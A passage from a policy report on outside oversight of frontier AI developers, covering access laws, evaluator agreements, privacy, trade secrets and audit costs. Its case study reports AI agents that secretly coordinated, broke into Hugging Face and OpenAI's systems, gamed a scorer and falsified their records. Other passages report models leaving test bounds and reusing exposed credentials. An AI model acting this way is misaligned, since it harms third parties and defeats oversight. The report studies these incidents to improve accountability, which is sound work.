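- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
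- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

The attack on Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting under this law, as Goyal and colleagues point out, since nobody died or was hurt. But OpenAI did notify the EU of the attack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. A definition that requires casualties gives an overseer almost no chance to learn from near misses, which aviation investigators treat as some of their most useful evidence.

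New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, largely follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they determine that one has occurred. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so state officials have no access under it yet.

The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, made the strongest American demands for evidence in 2026. It subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Axios reported later in October that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Subpoenas can obtain primary evidence that California's summaries do not provide. But the agency is using its power to investigate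 unfair or deceptive practices, which is much better suited to determining whether a company misled its customers than whether its next model is dangerous.

Members of Congress have proposed wider powers in three measures: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None of the three is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ in what would give the regulator its leverage over access:

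- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so evaluators would have no such standard to test a model against.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. A developer that withheld evidence would risk a delay to its own product.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

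The last of these comes closest to solving the completeness problem, since an evaluator who works in the building can hear about a document nobody thought to list. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A new Congress begins in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### Access by agreement

All other access depends on the developer's consent. Neither CAISI nor the UK AI Security Institute has statutory power to demand a model. Developers can grant deep access, but they can also allow very little time. The UK institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues, whose lowest recommended level of access allows at least 20 business days. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of private evaluators' work, according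 to Brundage and colleagues.

The EU's Code of Practice is meant to set a minimum level of access. Companies may sign it as a way of showing that they comply with the AI Act, and those that do commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code doesn't define "appropriate", so a company can choose its evaluator, offer only query access and say that it has complied. The AI Office, which enforces the Act, could challenge this, but the evaluator has no right of its own to insist on more. The Office's expectations may become more specific, since it has also sought advice on evaluators who work inside companies, in the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

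The AEF-1 standard (2025), which comes from people who work on evaluations, calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues). This wording is more useful than "appropriate" because it ties access to the question under study. An evaluator looking for a hidden trigger, for example, could say that queries alone are insufficient. But Charnock and colleagues observe that neither document specifies concretely when each method of access is necessary. The standard is also voluntary, so a developer doesn't have to agree with the evaluator's answer.

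For its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR saw non-public evidence from the participating companies, and those companies approved which parts of it were published. The companies probably wouldn't have taken part without this control, and the report made more evidence public than they were required to release. However, a reader who finds no evidence on some point can't tell whether METR found nothing or a company objected.

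The table compares the main arrangements using the six questions about any access right.

| Question | EU: general-purpose models | EU: high-risk systems | California: SB 53 | Voluntary testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What may the overseer see? | Documents and answers; in an evaluation, potentially code, weights and infrastructure | Documents and data sets; source code as a last resort | Incident reports and summaries of risk assessments | Whatever the agreement lists, often queries only |
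| Who chooses it? | The Commission, within what the task requires | The national authority, within what the task requires | The developer, within the law's definitions | The developer, after negotiation |
| When? | Since 2 August 2026; lawyers dispute its reach over testing before release | In practice, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Usually within 15 days of discovering an incident; summaries normally every three months | Often days or weeks before release |
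| By whom? | The AI Office and experts it appoints | National authorities; the AI Office for some products | The Office of Emergency Services | CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute or private evaluators |
| Who may refuse, and on what grounds? | A company that refuses risks a fine, which it can challenge in court | A company can argue that the conditions for source code are not met | A developer need not report what falls outside the definitions | The developer, on any grounds |
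| What may be published? | Findings without trade secrets | Findings without trade secrets | Anonymised annual summaries, from 2027 | What the agreement allows, often after company review |

### Protection for staff who speak up

A right to request documents is much more useful when employees can tell an overseer which documents exist. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected employees, contractors and former staff who report breaches of the AI Act. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has its own reporting tool for them. But the directive works through member states' laws, so an engineer dismissed in San Francisco would struggle to rely on it.

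California's SB 53 protects only those employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. SB 53 also forbids contracts that would prevent such reports, and requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. California's general whistleblower law covers other staff when they report something they reasonably believe to be illegal. A product engineer who discovers a danger that breaks no law may not be protected by either law.

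## What did investigators get to see after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face?

In August 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their findings from six days inside OpenAI. No law gave them a right to be there, and the incident fell below the reporting threshold in California's SB 53. They described their terms of access in unusual detail, so the case is a good test of what outsiders can find out when the company under investigation decides what they may see.

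The incident began when OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of them. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave each other messages, began looking for ways to cheat, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the break-in public, OpenAI connected it to its own agents. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

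### Seven questions and a date range

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on terms on 29 July. The team could try to answer seven questions:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together, and how?
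- Did the design of ExploitGym contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. It was fair, since impossible tasks led many agents to cheat, but it also shifted some attention from OpenAI to the outsiders who built the benchmark.

OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the evidence came from 7 July or later, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The team saw only one transcript from before 6 July. On that day, OpenAI replaced the software service that hosted the earlier messages, which erased them.

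Within those limits, the investigators had deep access. They read transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They worked on the company's premises, much as US Senate staff once read CIA records at a CIA facility. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and they received it several times.

The investigators had less freedom over what they published. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and the team paraphrased others. One paraphrased passage, about helping another agent with a software bug, appears to be one that OpenAI quoted word for word in its own blog post the same day. The limit left OpenAI freer than the investigators to quote the evidence, though the company may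 have had a sound commercial reason for it.

OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained the main model and how large the agents' budgets were. The investigators had one safeguard, a statement at the top of their report that tells readers whether OpenAI removed anything important that the text doesn't mention. It says that OpenAI did not.

### What the agreement left out

Under the agreement, the team's review did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. The team also could not examine whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

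OpenAI's own technical report describes several events that an outside investigator would want to examine. Around 26 May, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using such a board. The on-call responders advised that the test did not need to be stopped. From 13 to 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's internal systems and eventually gained administrator control of a research cluster.

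The period the investigators examined did not include the May events or most of the attack on OpenAI. It did include the alert of 27 June, but the seven questions were about what the agents did, not how staff responded. The public therefore has only the company's account of why nobody stopped the tests after that alert, which came eleven days before the new message board appeared.

OpenAI volunteered this information and conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings. But METR and Redwood had no mandate to confirm anything in OpenAI's report. They also did not see it before publication, whereas OpenAI commented on several drafts of theirs.

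Even a question within the agreed scope could get an incomplete public answer. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt it gave the agents. According to the investigators' summary, OpenAI told each agent to exploit one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail.

### How the findings changed over three visits

OpenAI originally planned for the team to spend two days on site, but invited it back twice. METR's timeline shows how much a report written after the first visit would have missed.

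| Visit | Evidence available | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts, then about 285; the full message board only late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts, with more time to study the board | A clearer view of the agents' reasoning and the kinds of message they sent, but great uncertainty about how sophisticated their coordination was |
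| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, for a total of about 1,300 after overlaps | A chronology of the agents' joint projects, and the discovery that some agents had falsified their own records |

OpenAI's first search looked for signs of the intrusion. To test how much that search had missed, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

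Investigators can partly solve the completeness problem by checking two records of the same events against each other. Here, the message board provided the second record. After the broader search, the team traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and believed it had found the source of six more. It concluded that it had slightly over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

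The investigators almost didn't get the wider data. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for it, but offered to continue without it as long as the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose that option because assembling the data would take substantial time. In the second draft, the investigators warned that the transcripts contained only a minority of the relevant activity and that they might have missed important events. OpenAI responded by collecting a fuller set and inviting them back. They could not demand the data, but in this case their ability to tell readers what was missing was enough to obtain it.

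Some conclusions changed as a result. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work of hundreds of others. They also found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the record of their actions, which an earlier search for deception had missed. These cases were small, obvious experiments, apparently meant to fool an automated scorer rather than human readers, but the team could not rule out subtler ones.

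The larger set also let investigators measure how common participation was. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack. A sample chosen for signs of intrusion would have been a poor basis for that figure, because it would tend to leave out agents that did not join.

By the third visit the team had not only more transcripts but also more computing capacity, better search methods and two weeks' familiarity with the material, so the timeline can't show how much the extra transcripts contributed. The investigators had access only while they were in the building, although they did much of their writing elsewhere. They note in several footnotes that they could not check details, including whether one agent carried out an experiment it had agreed to, because they were no longer on the premises.

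### AI agents did most of the reading

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Three people could not have read them in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The team estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. METR took no payment for the work. OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast the team could use the model, from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third.

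GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators found no case in which it lied to them, but they say they might have missed one, and that reading the transcripts could have made it more inclined to side with the agents it was studying. It did tend to adopt their point of view. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it replied that the first may have made the behaviour sound too concerning, partly because the other agents had approved the submission.

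The analysts also made plainer mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together they produced well over a thousand pages of results, more than the investigators had time to read and use. The investigators think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible on this schedule without AI. A model from another developer might have been less likely to sympathise with OpenAI's agents, but METR doesn't say whether the team could have used one.

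Because the team relied on AI, some of its findings are firmer than others. Its reconstructed timings held up well when checked against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied. Its figures for why agents joined the attack come from an AI analyst's reading of 100 transcripts, which nobody had time to inspect closely.

### What METR had asked for

METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. METR wants companies to systematically record cases in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and to have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access that METR thinks a thorough investigation needs.

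| METR's proposal | What the team got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for the main message board from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None; the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
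| Ideally, retraining experiments that leave out part of the data | None |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises |

The investigators got the most access to records of what had happened and the least to anything that could explain why. OpenAI says agents learned to communicate without permission because it had trained some of them to work in groups. One of its researchers suggested a similar explanation to the investigators, but they were not allowed to look into it.

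The investigators also couldn't test explanations on the main model. OpenAI (2026) had announced on 28 July, the day before the agreement, that it had encrypted the model. This was a defensible precaution, since the model had just broken into another company, but OpenAI could presumably restore it under secure conditions for a later investigation.

METR's proposal allows for narrower first investigations that establish basic facts quickly, and the work at OpenAI fits that description. Nobody has announced the fuller investigation that would follow.

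### Was it independent?

The investigators describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and note that the company shared more than a thousand transcripts during an unusually busy period. In Redwood Research's summary of the report, they say this access "sets an excellent precedent". Platformer also credits OpenAI with publishing more detail than American law required.

Critics object to OpenAI calling the work independent. The company set the dates, agreed to the questions, supplied the computing power, could redact the report and will decide whether to invite anyone next time. They argue that OpenAI gets credit for an outside investigation without the scrutiny that should come with one. Some want a neutral body with powers like those of American air accident investigators, and a law that makes companies submit to it after serious incidents.

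The report is some evidence against the strongest version of this criticism. OpenAI had said in July that the agents were intent on finding the test's solutions, but the investigators published their conclusion that most aimed to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. They also documented the gaps in their evidence with unusual care. The criticism is much stronger when applied to the investigation's scope. If the agreement keeps a team from examining the decisions of the company's staff, the team can be honest about everything it does examine and still produce a report that spares the company.

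The investigators' own account of their incentives also supports the critics. METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and the team admitted that fear of deterring future cooperation affected its judgement calls. The team doesn't say which passages that fear affected, so readers can't allow for it. OpenAI's comments on the drafts covered more than what to keep secret, and the team changed structure, emphasis and tone in response.

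## How do privacy, trade secrets and security limit what overseers see?

OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited the Hugging Face investigators to 30 public quotations. AI companies also restrict access to protect their users' privacy and to keep dangerous models away from criminals and hostile states. All three reasons can be genuine, but a company can also use any of them to hide something. An overseer can often prevent the harm that these restrictions are meant to prevent and still keep the audit finding, though some of the methods are slow or immature.

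### Privacy: what people tell a chatbot

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts, affairs and crimes. A stranger who reads a leaked conversation may identify the user from a job title and a town, even without a name. Companies therefore have a good reason not to hand conversation logs to outsiders.

But without those logs, an overseer can't measure harm in real use. A tester who pretends to be suicidal can show that a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous encouragement, but not how many suicidal people use the product, how often they get such encouragement, or whether months of conversation make them worse.

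A company might offer a summary instead, but a summary covers only the categories its staff thought to count. Overseers who draw their own random sample avoid that problem, but they will probably miss rare events. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 conversation in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of including at least one case. Overseers would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 such cases daily.

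Removing names and addresses from logs takes away little that an overseer needs. Removing ages, dates and the links between one user's conversations takes away much more, because the overseer can no longer tell whether the user was a child or whether the user's dependence grew over several weeks. Replacing each name with a random code keeps the links, but a reader might still recognise someone from what they wrote, and EU law still treats such records as personal data.

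The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't forbid this kind of oversight. It lets companies process personal data when a law requires it, and lets researchers and public authorities process such data for their work if they protect it and use only what they need. Processing sensitive data, such as health information, needs further justification. A company has a stronger legal basis for sharing logs when a statute requires it than when it shares them voluntarily, so an access right can protect the company as well as the overseer.

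Training data raises a related problem, because models can memorise personal records and repeat them. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes tests for this. An auditor might check whether a model predicts a real patient's record much better than an invented one of the same kind, which would suggest that the real record was in the training data. Such tests give only indirect evidence, and the auditor must already have the record. Searching the training data would settle the question. The company could run the auditor's search program on its own servers and release only the number of matches, so that nobody outside the company reads the records.

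### What happened when researchers asked for platform data

Researchers who study social media have lost much of the access that companies once gave them voluntarily. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Twitter, now X, ended free academic access to its data in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024.

The EU's Digital Services Act created a right to replace such favours. Under Article 40, researchers vetted by a national regulator can obtain non-public data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to EU society. Even for public data, the European Commission (2025) requires researchers to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep personal data safe and take only what they need. The regulator, not the platform, decides on the technical and legal arrangements,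 according to Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*. These can include a secure processing environment, where researchers analyse the data without taking it away, according to *Verified Researchers and Data Access* by HAKOM, Croatia's regulator. The Irish regulator can end access if a researcher no longer meets the conditions, according to an analysis on Mondaq.

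These rules answer most privacy objections on paper, but researchers have waited a long time in practice. One team asked for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. About 80 working days later, Ireland's regulator replied that the request failed five of seven conditions. The team's own account, DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), lists insufficient proof of security and confidentiality among the failures. Two of the team's members had taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 should work, so inexperience does little to explain the result.

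*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026 and none had obtained any data. A Commission official said the process was improving. In July the Commission accepted X's plan for giving researchers access and allowed X six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026).

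Researchers who do get access may receive less than they hoped for. The Act never defines "data", and *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) finds that platforms take the word to mean only aggregated, anonymised datasets that they have defined in advance. Monthly totals of harmful conversations, for example, would not show how any of those conversations became harmful.

This matters for AI because the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, explains this awkward label by noting that ChatGPT now includes search functions and that the Act has no category for very large AI services. OpenAI could therefore argue that researchers may see only conversations that involve a web search. If regulators reject that argument, vetted researchers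 will have a legal way to obtain the usage records that chatbot audits usually lack.

### Trade secrets: what a list of probabilities gives away

Some requests that sound harmless expose a company's secrets. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator can use a model's output probabilities to work out its size and parts of its architecture.

The method relies on basic algebra. Suppose a model chooses each word fragment from 100,000 candidates, and its last hidden layer contains 4,000 numbers. The model computes its scores as *z = Wh*, where *h* is the list of 4,000 numbers and *W* is a fixed table with 100,000 rows and 4,000 columns. Every list of 100,000 scores is a weighted sum of the same 4,000 columns. Once an evaluator has collected about 4,000 lists from different prompts, each new list is a combination of earlier ones. The evaluator can infer the layer's width from the number of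 lists needed to reach that point. An evaluator who sees the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the scores needs only a small correction, because the two differ by a constant within each list.

A competitor could use the width to estimate the model's size and running costs, but would still be far from able to reproduce the model. Revealing the width would therefore do the company modest harm. Withholding the probabilities can harm the audit more, since the simulated auditors in Goyal and colleagues' study needed numerical scores to detect swapped answers. The company could round the probabilities, or run the auditor's detector on its own servers and return only the result. Rounding also makes the evidence less precise, so the company and the auditor would have to test how much rounding the audit can tolerate.

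Auditors who review several companies could also pass on tacit knowledge without meaning to, as Charnock and colleagues point out. An auditor who knows that one company spent months on a training method that failed could save a rival those months just by looking doubtful when the rival suggests it. A non-disclosure agreement can't make anyone forget, so companies also use waiting periods. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, includes "cool off periods" and disclosure of conflicts of interest among its protocols. However, few people can do this work, and long waits make them less available. Long waits also limit how many companies an auditor sees, and an auditor who has seen only one can't tell whether its practices are unusually careless.

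Contracts often protect far more than technical secrets. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. The confidential information they cover includes the outputs of any unreleased model, anything an assessor creates by using one, and the terms of the agreement itself. Assessors need written approval to publish. OpenAI says it reviews their work for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has let METR, Apollo Research and others publish reports.

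The clause on unreleased models is hard to justify as protection for trade secrets. A competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build a model from reading that it deceived its testers in 5 percent of trials. Yet a company may use an unreleased model internally for months, and outsiders have no way to learn how it behaves except through such disclosures.

A newer agreement repeats the restriction but makes it more visible. In November 2026 the nonprofit research lab Transluce agreed to spend six weeks inside OpenAI reviewing its alignment tests, which check for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will study at least one internal-only model but may not publish results about it. OpenAI can also request redactions. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce will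 publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know where the gaps are. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, and safety researchers told NPR the programme falls far short of that (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

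### Security: stolen models and published weaknesses

If someone steals a model's weights, the company can't get them back. The thief can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model anywhere. An evaluator given a version that never refuses requests could misuse it without stealing anything. Governments may also object to access on national security grounds.

Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, rated eight types of access against eight security risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). They held three online workshops between October and December 2025, drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and civil society, and had drafts reviewed early in 2026. Google supported the project. A "high" rating means the access is a primary route to the harm,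 "medium" means it helps meaningfully, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The table gives the ratings for five of the risks; a dash means the paper gives no rating.

| Type of access | Copying the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering with it | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading model internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
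| Changing model internals, including fine-tuning | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Settings and standing instructions | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Connected tools and systems | – | – | – | Medium | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

The ratings are expert judgements, which the paper calls indicative. They weaken the argument that black-box access is safe and all deeper access is dangerous. Fine-tuning is among the best ways to find hidden abilities, but the paper rates the power to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access. Evaluators can avoid much of that risk by fine-tuning an isolated copy that the company later deletes, and the paper lists such sandboxed fine-tuning among its remedies.

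The matrix doesn't estimate how much an auditor adds to existing risk. Any customer can send queries, for example, so the "high" rating for bypassing safeguards through queries is no reason to keep evaluators out. Most of the paper's real-world examples didn't involve evaluators. In one, OpenAI suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of harvesting its models' outputs through an ordinary interface. In another, American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets.

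The closest example to a leak from an audit is the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. In February 2023 Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. This is a strong argument against sending weights to evaluators, but only a weak argument against letting them work on the company's machines. RUSI's own summary of the paper recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation.

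### When outside tests got out of bounds

Two incidents in July 2026 gave companies a better argument for caution. OpenAI (2026) described both in a statement on 4 August.

The UK AI Security Institute was testing whether AI agents could break into a simulated network. It had switched off the filters that block hacking requests, to measure the models' underlying ability, and had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. The institute found 19 events in which agents went outside the exercise, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model reused an access token that another company's agent had left exposed. In the other, it opened a server containing attack code to the public internet, though there is no evidence that anyone connected to it. The institute noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained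 the activity within about an hour.

The other test, by the security company Irregular, was supposed to have no internet connection, but a configuration error gave it one. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. The model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise, and operated it using credentials it found.

OpenAI responded by announcing a review of third-party testing. The review would cover how the company assesses requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, and what it expects of testers on isolation, credentials, monitoring and when to stop. OpenAI announced no new limits and said it wanted to preserve rigorous independent evaluation.

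If the review led OpenAI to stop supplying models with reduced safeguards, evaluators could no longer tell a model that can't hack from one that refuses to. Neither incident justifies ending that access. Irregular's network was wrongly configured, and the UK institute acknowledged that it hadn't told the agents exactly how they could use the internet. OpenAI's agents had escaped from one of its own tests that same month, so carelessness isn't unique to outside testers. Better isolation would preserve most of the findings, but it would make the tests somewhat less realistic because real attackers have internet access.

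An audit report can be a security risk if it includes a working method for defeating a model's safeguards. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI asked for time to fix such weaknesses before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly agree to this kind of delay when they find software flaws. The delay needs a fixed end date, or a company could block publication by never finishing the repair. In the meantime, the assessor could announce that a serious flaw exists and when the details will be published.

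### Examining a model without taking a copy

The simplest method is a secure room on the company's premises. The company vets the auditors, gives them devices, logs what they do and checks what they take out. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". By November 2026 OpenAI had named four organisations for on-site work: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The company can still see what its visitors are looking at. Access also ends when they leave, as the Hugging Face investigators discovered when they later wanted to check details.

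A controlled interface can give off-site auditors "de facto" white-box access. The auditor sends a request, such as to fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on chosen examples. The company's software checks that the request is permitted, carries it out and returns the result without the weights. If the list of permitted operations is long enough, auditors can still find most of what they would with full white-box access. But the company writes that list, and the auditor has to trust that the software is connected to the right model.

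The interface can protect individuals in usage records by adding random noise to each count, a technique called differential privacy. Including or removing one person's data can then change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e* to the power of epsilon, where epsilon is a setting that controls the protection. If each person adds at most one to a count, an epsilon of 0.1 requires noise with an average size of about 10, which hardly affects a true count of 12,000 but makes the answer useless if the true count is 6. The technique therefore suits common harms much better than rare ones.

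A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. An audit inside one would go as follows:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a testing program.
2. The chip loads the program and issues a signed fingerprint of it, which both sides check.
3. The company sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test questions.
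4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed result.

An enclave lets an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the questions to the company, so the company can't train the model to pass. But the enclave can run only the program that both sides approved, so it is poorly suited to an open-ended search. All parties currently have to be online at the same time, according to Charnock and colleagues. The fingerprint shows which program ran, but not whether the company supplied the same weights that it uses for customers.

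A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof can help with that last problem. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that, for practical purposes, matches only its model's weights. When the auditor asks a question, the company returns the answer with a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced it. The auditor can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights. If the company also had to attach proofs to customers' answers, an auditor posing as a customer could detect whether the company was using a different model for them. However, producing a proof takes far more computing power than producing the answer. Charnock and colleagues judge that both enclaves and proofs probably need to become more efficient and less burdensome before companies can rely on them at scale.

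### Telling a necessary restriction from a convenient one

An overseer who meets a refusal can ask the company five questions:

- What specific harm would this access cause, and to whom?
- Would it add much to the risk that customers, employees and contractors already pose?
- Which finding would the refusal prevent, and what other method would preserve it?
- Has the company disclosed similar material when that suited it?
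- When does the restriction end, and can anyone outside the company overrule it?

An overseer usually learns the most from the third question. A company worried about a real harm should welcome a method that avoids it, so objecting to every method suggests that the company wants to avoid the finding.

A company can easily justify refusing to send weights to an auditor's office, because a theft would be irreversible, customers don't have the weights, and auditors can reach nearly all the same findings through a good interface. It can also justify refusing to hand over raw conversations, but not refusing to run an auditor's counting program on them inside its own systems.

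OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is too broad. It covers harmless results along with sensitive ones, and it has no stated end date for a model that OpenAI never releases. Transluce can appeal to the safety committee, but that committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation. A narrower rule could let assessors publish how often an internal-only model misbehaved without revealing how OpenAI built it.

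## How do cost and time limit what overseers can find?

An evaluator may have permission to run any test but have only three days, a small computing budget and two people to read the results. Goyal and colleagues found that queries and computing power can partly substitute for deeper access, but both cost money. When evaluators run short of time or money, they are most likely to miss rare faults and abilities that take a long time to bring out.

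### How many queries does it take to find a rare fault?

Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in every 10,000 queries, and an evaluator sends it 3,000. Each query has a 99.99 percent chance of missing the fault, and the chance that all 3,000 miss it is about 74 percent. The evaluator therefore has only about a 26 percent chance of seeing the fault even once. For a fault rate *p* and *n* independent queries, the probability of finding the fault at least once is:

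1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Raising that probability to about 95 percent takes 30,000 queries. By the same formula, an evaluator who finds no faults in 3,000 queries can be 95 percent confident only that the fault rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

Real tests are usually less likely to find a fault than the formula suggests. The formula assumes the queries are independent, but 3,000 queries made by rewording 30 questions may reveal little more than the original 30. It also assumes the evaluator recognises every fault. If an automated grader misses half of them, the chance of catching at least one fault in 30,000 queries falls from 95 percent to about 78 percent.

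An evaluator needs far fewer queries if they are well targeted, because *p* is the fault rate among the queries the evaluator sends, not among those customers send. If the fault is 50 times as common in conversations about mixing medicines, an evaluator who asks only about that needs about 600 queries for a 95 percent chance of finding it. A company can therefore save an evaluator a lot of work by sharing internal test results that suggest what to ask about. But to estimate how many customers encounter the fault, the evaluator also needs to know how often customers discuss mixing medicines. If the evaluator picks the wrong subject, *p* may be zero, and no number of queries will find the fault.

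### What testing costs

Simple queries are cheap. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, 30,000 exchanges of 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens each would cost about $1,440 in total.

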